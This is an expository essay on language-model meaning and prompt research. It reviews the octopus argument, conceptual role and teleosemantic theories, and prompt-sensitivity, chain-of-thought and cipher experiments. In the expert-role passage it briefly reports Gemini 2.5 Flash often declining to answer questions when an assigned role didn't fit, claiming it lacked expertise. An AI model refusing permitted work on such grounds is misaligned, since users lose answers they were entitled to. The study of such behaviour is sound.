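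Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how far such hints could take an ideal learner. They gave it an oracle that compares any two expressions e and e′ in any context κ:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

The learner may ask the oracle finitely many questions about each expression, but the oracle never reveals the expression's value. The learner must then assign the expression a representation. It succeeds if a second procedure, without access to the oracle, can use these representations to decide whether two expressions have the same value in any context where both are allowed. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation. It requires less than knowing the values, because a learner could group "2+6" with "5+3" without knowing that both equal eight.

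Emulation is provably possible for every language in which an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the expression. The position of the first match becomes the representation. In a language of whole numbers and plus signs, the first match for both "2+6" and "5+3" is "8", so they get the same representation, while "2+5" gets the position of "7". Comparisons are therefore enough to recover every equality in simple arithmetic.

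When values depend on context, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues showed this with a family of small languages based on Python, each with its own hidden constant M, which may be infinite. Every program contains some number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M and False otherwise. The learner has to find out when this function has the same value as True, and can ask an oracle about particular values of n. Suppose the oracle answers "same" for n = 5, n = 40 and n = 1,000. These answers fit an infinite M, for which the answer is always "same", but they also fit M = 1,001, for which the answer at n = 2,000 is "different". M could always be one more than the largest number the learner has tried, so no finite list of questions is enough for the whole family.

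This theorem is correct, but it shows little about chatbots. Merrill and colleagues state that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect natural language to be harder, if anything. Their definition of understanding allows no mistakes, whereas people who understand a language often make them. The proof also requires numbers without an upper limit. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Their model also excludes sentences such as "the dog is barking", which is true on some days and false on others, because an expression's value in the model depends only on the surrounding text.

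The theorem also doesn't show that grounding is what the learner lacks. A programmer who could run these programs and see their output, but couldn't see M, would have the same problem. After getting True for n = 5, 40 and 1,000, she still couldn't tell M = 1,001 from M = infinity, because she would have only finitely many observations.

### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think the octopus story assumes what it should prove, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though nobody can point to either. Even the meaning of a concrete term such as "postage stamp" doesn't seem to depend on what stamps look like. A country could issue stamps that were made of glass, too small to see, or recorded only online, and we would accept them all as stamps. We know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp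 and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards arrived, nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with them.

According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. On this view, a language model has part of the concept of a stamp if its internal states for "stamp", "letter" and "payment" are related in roughly the way ours are. Text is evidence about those relations, because people who had the concepts wrote it.

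The examples don't quite refute Bender and Koller, who never said that every word needs a physical object. They define meaning by communicative intent, and say that an intent can be about a bank account or a purely hypothetical world. A person who talks about a perpetual motion machine has such an intent.

Piantadosi and Hill have a stronger reply to the claim that text carries too little signal. Like Bender and Koller, they describe text as a projection, something like a shadow, of what people think and intend. Bender and Koller conclude that recovering the intents from text alone is hopeless. Piantadosi and Hill point to a 1980 result on dynamical systems, which shows that one can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single changing quantity. They don't prove that text is such a record, but a projection can evidently preserve more than one would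 guess.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick which suggests that text preserves at least some structure of this kind. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, grids of zeros containing a single 1, together with the direction in which the 1 lay. After seeing examples of northerly and easterly directions only, GPT-3 could name southerly and westerly ones, even when the grids had been rotated so that it couldn't rely on the usual pairings. In a similar test with colours, given as numerical screen values, it could name blues after seeing only examples of reds. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the points of the compass relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to match them to directions in the grid.

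The need for those examples is also the main difficulty for conceptual role theory. If you turn a compass rose upside down, every direction still has the same neighbours, so the relations alone don't settle which way is north. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that different things in the world can share the same structure. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar objection to inferentialism, a related theory that locates meaning in the inferences people draw with a word, and argues that it too needs some interaction with the world. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words, and accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Bender and Koller allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning", so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

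Another reply accepts that meaning involves reference but denies that each speaker needs personal contact with the thing referred to. We can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him, or the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because we belong to a community that has long used these words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that a model trained on the community's writings may inherit reference in the same way. They may be right, but a real parrot that squawks "Peano" presumably doesn't refer to anyone, so the word's history can't be enough. People who hold this view need to explain what a model has that the parrot lacks.

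### Meaning through selection

Goldstein and Levinstein start with the system's internal states. They ask what makes such a state a representation of something, and go through several philosophical answers. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and it gets that function from a history of selection. Toads, for instance, have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. Toads with these states caught more flies, so natural selection favoured the states, and on this view that history gives them their content.

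Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a kind of selection, because the algorithm keeps parameter settings that lower the penalty. Unlike mutations, the adjustments in training aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters to the theory.

It is harder to say what training selects for. Pretraining scores a network only on the probability it gives to the next token. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can help with this, since a model will continue a physics textbook better if it has learned some physics. This is plausible for physics textbooks. But suppose that most of the training text repeats a mistake, such as that bulls charge at a cape because it is red. A network that tracked the facts about bulls would then get a higher penalty than one that predicted the mistake. So the function of the relevant state may be to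 track what people write about bulls. The difference is easy to overlook because what people write often agrees with the facts.

Even if the teleosemantic reply succeeds, it doesn't give Bender and Koller everything they ask for. Goldstein and Levinstein separate whether a model's internal states represent the world from whether its sentences mean anything. Communicative intent also seems to require goals, and they find the evidence that language models have stable goals suggestive but inconclusive. They have no firm view about the octopus. The octopus can predict what people will say about the catapult, so it carries information about it, but they can't tell whether any of its internal states have the right causes, structure or history.

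### Whose standard?

In *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025), Łukasz Borchmann, a researcher at the software company Snowflake, rejects what he calls the "theory-laden standards" by which critics judge language models. He prefers the approach of the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything that people say and write. Borchmann says we accept a calculator's answers without demanding that it know what "1+2" truly means.

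Borchmann is right that the octopus argument depends on a theory of meaning. Bender and Koller call theirs a working definition and made it as general as they could. But Mańczak's definition is also a theory, and a convenient one, because if language is simply text, then a good model of text is automatically a good model of language. Borchmann says it doesn't matter whether a model that uses "justice" correctly has anything like human understanding. That is reasonable for the owner of the kettle shop, who only needs "17 days" to appear on the screen, but it doesn't answer Bender and Koller, who were asking about understanding.

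Mańczak did not treat meaning as a matter of words alone. In the passage Borchmann quotes, Mańczak says that most words can be defined using other words, but that some meanings must be taken as self-evident or the definitions would be circular. Bender and Koller make much the same point with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a Chinese dictionary.

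### Pictures, and a survey from 2022

The argument has always been limited to systems that learn from text alone. In 2020 Bender and Koller said that photographs, or records of whether a conversation had succeeded, could teach some meaning, to the extent that such data represent what speakers intend. In 2026 Bender conceded that models trained on images as well as text can meet the 2020 definition in a thin way. A model trained on captioned photographs connects the word "kettle" with pictures of kettles, which are outside language. "Thin" seems fair, though, since the model can learn little from a picture of a kettle about what a customer wants when she asks how to return one.

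Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the grounding objection fragile. Models that take in pictures have essentially the same network design as models that don't, so the objection can only be about the training data. Bender and Koller did base their objection on the training data, but that means their conclusion doesn't carry over unchanged to the many current chatbots that accept images.

In 2021 the question still looked open to Potts, Icard and colleagues, who wrote the chapter on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They thought that scepticism about future models might be premature, but they also didn't consider it obvious that such models could ever understand language. A year later Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, put the question to people who had recently published in the field. These were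 the shares who agreed, among respondents who took a side:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Some model trained on images or other data as well could do so | 67% |
| Tests that use only text can, in principle, measure understanding | 36% |

The survey took place in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out, and 327 people responded, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. They were also much more likely than Europeans to say that a text-only model could understand (61% against 31%), so the 51% may overstate agreement in the field. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked what some future model could do given enough data and computing power. The answers therefore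 don't show how many respondents thought that GPT-3 understood anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites the survey in 2026 as evidence that the field is split, but opinions may well have changed since 2022.

### Which part of the argument a test can reach

Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, like Floridi's definition of intelligence, cannot be tested. Even if a model gave A perfect advice about her catapult, Bender and Koller could still ask whether it had understood any intent.

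The prediction that the octopus will give itself away is testable. A model trained only to predict text would refute it by reliably giving useful answers about devices that no text had described before.

It is less clear whether any behaviour would count against the claim that text carries too little signal. Bender and Koller come close to naming a result that would. In 2018, researchers trained translation systems on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that such a result might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding.

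A defender of the argument can say the same about arithmetic, the bear and every other task a language model manages, unless she said before the test which tasks require meaning.

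## How prompt experiments produce testable descriptions

The simplest experiment on a language model is to change one thing in its prompt and see whether the output changes. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue that this is a proper scientific method, and that many researchers look down on it because they confuse it with prompt engineering.

### Prompt engineering and prompt science

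Prompt engineering, in Holtzman and Tan's terms, is the search for the prompt that works best for one model, one task and one set of data. The engineer often uses brute force and doesn't try to find out why the chosen prompt works best. The owner of the kettle shop is doing prompt engineering if she tries fifty versions of her assistant's instructions and keeps the one that gets the return period right most often. This improves her assistant but doesn't give her a general claim that anyone could dispute.

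Prompt science uses a model's inputs to discover and confirm regularities in its outputs. Holtzman and Tan require its claims to be falsifiable, such as the claim that adding "let's think step by step" to the end of a prompt improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

Researchers usually notice a regularity by chance before they test it, in what Holtzman and Tan call exploratory prompting. For instance, somebody noticed that GPT-2 would summarise an article if "TL;DR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") came after it. A prompting study then varies prompts in a planned way to find out whether the regularity is real, because first impressions are often wrong. Exploratory prompting suggested that an early version of GPT-4 had several striking new abilities, but a later prompting study, "Embers of Autoregression", found that some of them didn't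 extend to closely related tasks.

An experimenter can ask the same model a slightly different question without the first conversation affecting its answer. This is an advantage over psychology experiments, in which a person may remember the first question.

### What counts as a behaviour

A prompting study needs a behaviour to measure, and Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, had already proposed a definition. They treat a model M as a function that takes an input from a set X and some randomness from a source R, and returns an output in a set Y:

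M: X × R → Y

A behaviour B takes the same input but returns only a prediction about some feature of the output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself:

B: X → F

A behaviour, in this sense, is a rule for predicting one aspect of what a model does, so it is closely related to a testable description.

A rule is informative to the extent that its prediction reduces our uncertainty about the output. Holtzman and colleagues measure this with mutual information:

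I = H(output) − H(output | prediction)

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Suppose the kettle assistant gives the right return period in 90% of replies when the relevant sentence is on page twenty and in 50% when it is on page ten, and that the prompts are split evenly between the two. Overall, 70% of replies are right, so there are 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the next reply will be right. For someone who knows the page, the uncertainty is 0.73 bits on average. The rule about pages therefore removes about 0.15 bits, or a sixth of the original uncertainty.

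The parrot description scores zero on this measure because it leads to the same prediction for every prompt. It could still be true, since "The assistant always replies in English" also scores zero and may be true and useful to know.

A high score isn't enough either. If the program always picks the most likely token, then a complete copy of the model predicts every output perfectly and explains nothing. Holtzman and colleagues therefore look for the rule that minimises

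length of the rule + α × H(output | prediction)

where α sets how much accuracy counts against brevity. The score also depends on which prompts the experimenter averages over. A rule that works well on customers' questions may be useless on random strings of characters, and this is one reason why a testable description has to state its conditions.

Benchmark scores don't supply rules of this kind. Holtzman and colleagues compare them to performance data on a bicycle, from which nobody could work out its gears. For example, a good summary usually has to repeat unfamiliar names from the article, but a high summarization score doesn't show how reliably the model copies them. A score may not even reflect the skill the benchmark is meant to test. SNLI tests whether a system can tell if one sentence follows from another, but researchers found that systems could do well on it without reading the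 first sentence. A surprising gap between two scores can show researchers where to look, but they still have to read the outputs to find out what the model is doing.

### One study from hypothesis to result

*Prompting Science Report 1*, by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025), tested whether small changes to a prompt affect how well a model answers hard science questions. It used the 198 multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, a benchmark on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%.

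The standard prompt has a short opening, the question, and then an instruction about how to format the answer. In one variant, the researchers dropped the formatting instruction. In two others, they changed the opening to "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They tested every prompt on the same dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, with the same hidden instruction and a temperature of 0.

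The researchers ran each prompt 100 times on every question, for a total of 19,800 runs per prompt and model. The answers varied between runs even at temperature 0, where chance should play almost no part. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o got about 47% of the questions right in at least 51 of the 100 runs, but only about 30% right in all 100.

The measure is the share of questions that a model passes, so it depends on the pass mark. Meincke and colleagues used three. The table shows how many percentage points the formatting instruction added:

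| Correct runs needed, out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| 90 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

To test whether such gaps could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the prompt labels on the results 5,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large as the real one. At the strictest pass mark, this happened in fewer than one in a thousand shuffles for both models. Frequent gaps of that size would have counted against the claim that the instruction makes a difference.

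Meincke and colleagues don't mention fixing a criterion in advance, which matters because they made 36 comparisons (two models, three pass marks and six pairs of prompts). At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those should look significant by luck alone. The formatting result at the strictest mark remains significant after correcting for this. The only sign that politeness mattered overall was that GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "please" than with "I order you" at the most lenient mark, and that result does not remain significant. Shuffling produced a gap of that size about six times in a thousand, but the standard correction for 36 comparisons requires fewer than 1.4 times in a thousand.

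In the table, the effect of the formatting instruction disappears at the lenient mark, so the instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them with questions they usually got wrong. It may not even have changed which answers the models chose, only made those answers easier for the grading program to find. If the program fails to find the answer in a few loosely worded replies out of a hundred, the question fails the strictest mark but still passes the most lenient one. An experimenter could check this by reading the failed replies.

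Politeness had almost no effect on average, but it had large effects on individual questions. On one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 percentage points between the polite and commanding prompts, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 runs per prompt, these differences are far too large to be due to chance. Nobody knows how to predict which questions will benefit from which prompt, so users can't do much with the finding.

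The study used only one wording for each tone, so the 61 points may come from the word "order" or the length of the sentence rather than from politeness. To test politeness itself, an experimenter would need to compare perhaps twenty polite wordings with twenty rude ones.

The group also reports that neither model did significantly better than random guessing at the strictest threshold, which required a correct answer in all 100 runs. It puts random guessing at 25%, which is right for a guesser who picks one answer and repeats it in every run. A guesser who picked again each time would almost never get all 100 right, so the comparison makes the models look worse than they were.

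### What other studies have found

The best-known result on formatting is from 2023. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, for example by writing "PASSAGE" for "Passage" or by using a different separator in place of a colon. They kept the instructions, the worked examples and the order of the examples the same. For each of 53 tasks they calculated

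spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

With ten randomly chosen formats, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats and a maximum of 56. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion version of LLaMA-2 led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in a different format.

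These models responded to something besides meaning, since a colon wouldn't affect a reader who responded only to meaning. This seems to support the parrot description, but it doesn't show that the models ignored meaning. People, too, may do worse on a badly printed exam. Holtzman and Tan suggest a cause that fits the parrot description. They write that a comma may seem meaningless to us, but perhaps correctly placed commas tended to come before correct answers in the training text.

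*The language of prompting* (2023) tested the widespread assumption that prompts work best when they use common words in common arrangements, and concluded that researchers should reconsider it. It also found that changing a prompt's wording could change a model's accuracy by more than five points, even when the model had been trained to follow instructions and the task had been part of that training.

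Two studies from 2022 changed the content of prompts. Sewon Min and colleagues gave models worked examples with random labels, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative", and found that accuracy fell only a little. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick gave models irrelevant or misleading instructions for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models often learned the task as quickly as with sensible instructions. The models in these studies evidently used only part of the content of their prompts. But both studies predate ChatGPT, so neither is a good basis for claims about current models.

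Wording can still affect results. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of how to link software requirements to each other automatically, reports notable effects from minor changes such as replacing "fulfill" with "directly fulfill". But "directly" changes the meaning of the instruction, so a careful human reader might also have answered differently. To show that a model is sensitive to form, an experimenter needs pairs of prompts with the same meaning.

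*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton group, tested popular prompting tricks on five models. The models answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions with eight different additions to the prompt, including a threat to kick a puppy and a tip of a trillion dollars. On GPQA, only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, when about two would be expected by chance, and the effects were small. An addition framed as an email about shutting the model down lowered two Gemini models' scores on the engineering questions because they responded to the email and neglected the question. An addition about a mother who needs cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on those questions by almost ten points, and nobody has explained why.

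The study also reports swings of up to 36 points on single questions. These are less convincing than those in the group's first report, because each prompt had only 25 runs per question. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two batches of 25 runs with the same prompt will differ by 36 points or more about once in 65 tries. The study's GPQA data allow nearly 8,000 such comparisons.

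Many companies advise users to begin a prompt with a role, such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". The usual reasoning is that words about expertise occur near correct answers in text, so they should make correct answers more likely. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, including some trained to reason at length. On GPQA, no expert role reliably improved accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. Roles that implied ignorance, such as a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese, often lowered it. The models can apparently adjust their answers to a role, so expert roles may have failed to help because the models were already trying to answer correctly.

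Gemini 2.0 Flash was again an exception. Five expert roles improved its answers on a second benchmark, in one case by nine points. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gain. When the role didn't fit the question, it often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

### Does "let's think step by step" still help?

The phrase became famous in 2022, when Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that it led models to write out their reasoning and get more problems right. This could work because each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so it doesn't have to produce the final answer in one go.

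Later research narrowed the claim. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (CoT means "chain of thought") combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. This is a good testable description because anyone can check for an equals sign.

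Developers then began training models to reason before answering, even when the user doesn't ask them to. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples, and Holtzman and Tan see them as descendants of the phrase. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the phrase on seven open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters, using six sets of mathematics problems. It still raised accuracy in 28 of the 42 combinations of model and problem set, made no difference in 7 and lowered it in 7. The largest model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 42% to 76%. Another model solved 11 of 30 harder competition problems without the phrase but only one with it.

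The phrase is probably less useful than these numbers suggest. Ge and colleagues' plain prompt consisted of the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer". This invites a model to answer immediately, and the models often did so after fewer than 30 tokens. The smallest model got only 6% of a set of primary-school word problems right, against 33% with the phrase. On the 30 hard problems, the largest model kept reconsidering its work ("Wait, ..."), on average 414 times per problem, and the phrase reduced this to about eight. This sounds like the repetition loops that Holtzman and colleagues mention. So the phrase may mainly have repaired a bad prompt. The experiment supports a description of what happens with this bare template at temperature 0, but it gives little evidence about what happens when someone types a problem into an ordinary chat window.

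Results on worked examples support the same conclusion. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the score of Ge and colleagues' largest model on the hard problems from 10% to 57%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), which started from a stronger baseline, found that adding examples helped recent models little or not at all.

In late 2025, it still helped to tell models that don't reason unless asked to reason step by step. *QuantumBench* (2025) gave ten such models quantum science problems with and without that instruction. Some of the strongest, including GPT-5's chat version and Qwen3-Max, improved the most, while many older, weaker models improved very little.

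The claim that "the phrase improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks" therefore became a poor guide to many new models after about three years. Whether it holds depends on the type of model rather than its age, so a description that named the type would have lasted longer. But nobody could have known in 2022 to include this condition, because models trained to reason at length didn't exist yet.

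### Findings that expire, and findings without a theory

Critics of prompt experiments point out that a finding may hold for only one version of one model. According to *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025), people must retune their prompts whenever they switch to a different model, another size of the same model or a new release. *TraceLLM* adds that a company may update a model without announcing it, perhaps during an experiment.

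Holtzman and Tan reply that the most important techniques, such as giving examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, have worked across many families of large models. They think comparing models is useful because it separates fundamental abilities from the quirks of one product. This is a fair reply, but they chose those techniques after seeing which ones lasted. Small findings typically don't carry over from one model to another, as when expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash but did nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

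Descriptions of a model's behaviour can expire, but this is manageable if people date their findings and repeat the experiments. Sclar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 320 prompt formats for less than ten dollars per task on average, so retesting is often cheap. Retesting is impossible if the company has withdrawn the model, which is a good reason to use models whose parameters anyone can download.

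A second complaint is that the field has many small findings and no theory. Holtzman and Tan compare prompt researchers to plant breeders, who knew how to bring out desirable traits in crops long before anyone understood genes. But breeders had some general rules, such as that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and it isn't obvious that prompt research has many rules as broad. Holtzman and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023 and asked for a few simple rules that hold across tasks, which their formula favours. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* (2026) tests a candidate for such a rule, that measurable linguistic properties of a prompt predict how well a model will do. It uses one task, sorting software requirements into two classes, so even a clear success would leave open whether the same properties matter for other tasks. General rules about prompt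 layout seem unlikely, because Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another.

### What the measurements measure

Perhaps the most serious problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) warns that a model often fails at a task and then succeeds once someone rewords the request, so a failure with one prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. A single success is also weak evidence that the model has the ability in general, especially if someone picked it for a demonstration.

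Scoring methods also cause problems. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability. The spreads were even larger when they scored the text it generated. That second method partly measures whether the model gives a permitted answer at all, and a model that can identify the right answer may still fail to give it in the required form.

Researchers can also obtain almost any result by trying enough prompts. Critics call this prompt hacking, by analogy with running statistical tests until one comes out significant. Holtzman and Tan reply that only a model combined with a prompt and a sampling method can answer questions, so if a better prompt yields better answers, the whole system really has that ability. They are right about what a system can do at its best. But if a researcher tries fifty prompts on 200 questions and reports the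 best score, some of her success will be luck, and she could estimate how much by testing that prompt on new questions. If she tuned the prompt for her favourite model but not for its rival, comparing the two means very little. Reporting the whole range of scores over plausible formats, as Sclar and colleagues propose, is better than reporting the maximum.

Some sceptics would welcome more experiments of this kind. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) rejects the claim that language models are intelligent and asks for "clear descriptions of what machines do". If a model passes the bar exam, he thinks we should say only that it behaves as if it knows the law, and he doubts that it does even this in ways that matter to legal practice, such as valuing truth. This is an objection about construct validity. A researcher could follow it up by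 testing how often the model invents a precedent when the real ones don't support the client.

Salvaggio himself writes that a language model shuffles language and shifts words towards their most plausible neighbours. This description is less helpful because it can't be used to predict what the model will do with a given prompt. He comes much closer to what he asks for when he discusses programming. Code either runs or it doesn't, so anyone can count how many of a model's programs work.

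## Experiments where the instruction and familiar text patterns disagree

In most prompt experiments, the right answer is also a likely piece of text. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it may have used a fact or only a frequent sequence of words, and the output is the same either way. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a task where following the instruction produces a different output from the one most likely in ordinary text.

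### From a training objective to predictions

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of them chosen to push the models towards unusual text. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the words before it. The "embers" are traces this training leaves in how the models perform tasks that seem unrelated to prediction.

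The argument starts from a habit of biologists, who explain an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors had to solve. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, remembers places better than the related scrub jay, which relies less on buried food. What a language model has to do in pretraining is predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions from this:

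1. A model does worse on a rare task than on a common one, even if the two are equally complex.
2. It does worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task leaves nothing to chance.
3. It also does worse when the input is improbable, but this effect is smaller.

The first prediction follows from the fact that neural networks generally get better at a task with more examples of it. The second is less obvious, and McCoy and colleagues support it with Bayes' rule. The model has to find the output that is most probable given the input, and

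P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last factor is the probability of the output as a piece of text, whatever the input was.

The main example is the shift cipher, in which the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, returning to a after z. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" because o moves to b, w to j and l to y. Only "owl" turns into "bjy", so someone who has mastered the cipher can decode it without considering whether "owl" is a likely word.

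A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly is in a different position. Suppose it has decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their" and has reached the last word, "bjy". It estimates a 90% chance that "owl" would be written as "bjy". It also estimates, wrongly, a 1% chance that "own" would be (the correct code for "own" is "bja"). Suppose too that ordinary text would continue this sentence with "own" 30% of the time and with "owl" 0.001% of the time. Then the two candidates score

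own: 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003

owl: 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009

and "own" wins by more than 300 to one, although the model's knowledge of the cipher strongly favoured "owl". If the model had known that "own" can't turn into "bjy", the first factor for "own" would have been zero and the likely ending would have lost.

These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did make this mistake with this sentence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network should behave much like a system that multiplies probabilities in this way, not that it actually multiplies them.

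### Probable and improbable answers

To test the second prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two stranger versions of each. For the first, they used another language model to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the second, they shuffled the words of the first version, leaving the opening and closing words in place. They then encoded all the sentences in rot-13. The coded versions were about equally improbable, so any difference in accuracy should come from the answers.

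GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The table gives its accuracy on this and four other tasks:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a sentence from rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
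| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to its end and adds "ay". The swapping task has the largest gap but is the hardest to interpret because its inputs and answers share nearly all their words. McCoy and colleagues therefore couldn't fully separate the effect of an improbable answer from that of an improbable input, though further experiments suggested that the effect came from the answer.

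McCoy and colleagues also predicted which mistakes the models would make. They changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "others" to "otters" or "big" to "beige", and asked for the decoded text. Both models gave the plausible word more often than the correct one. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because strange sentences could be harder for many reasons, but few would lead a model to write "others" for "otters". McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would sometimes do the same, but they didn't test people on any of these tasks, so the study doesn't show how much the models differ from us.

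GPT-4's mistakes were most parrot-like on the least familiar ciphers. With a shift of 10, which is rare, its answers had little to do with the input and were often famous sayings. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The formula accounts for this because, when a model has little information about which text would produce the code, the first factor is nearly the same for every candidate, so the model outputs the most familiar one.

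Some errors don't fit the formula. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", a much more common word. McCoy and colleagues point out that the instructions were about ciphers, which probably made related words more likely. Such an error is still due to word statistics, but to which words tend to occur together rather than to how probable the answer is.

The third prediction also held, though the evidence is weaker. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% of improbable ones, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

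### Common and rare tasks

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. There are 25 possible shifts, and a person who can undo a shift of 1 and a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the obvious example for explaining the cipher, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

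Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. When asked to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, GPT-4 was correct in 33% of cases. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it got every answer wrong. It correctly joined the first letters of a list of words in 76% of cases, but the second letters in only 3%.

GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web text mentions about 150 times less often. Number sorting provides a control for whether sorting backwards is simply harder. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which web text mentions about equally often.

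GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which fits the account poorly because rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in the web sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published the training text.

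McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. They used plain prompts for most of the experiments because these lowered performance equally in both halves of each comparison. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on the ciphers improved decoding a good deal, but the models still did better with common shifts and probable sentences.

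### A sceptical description that made predictions

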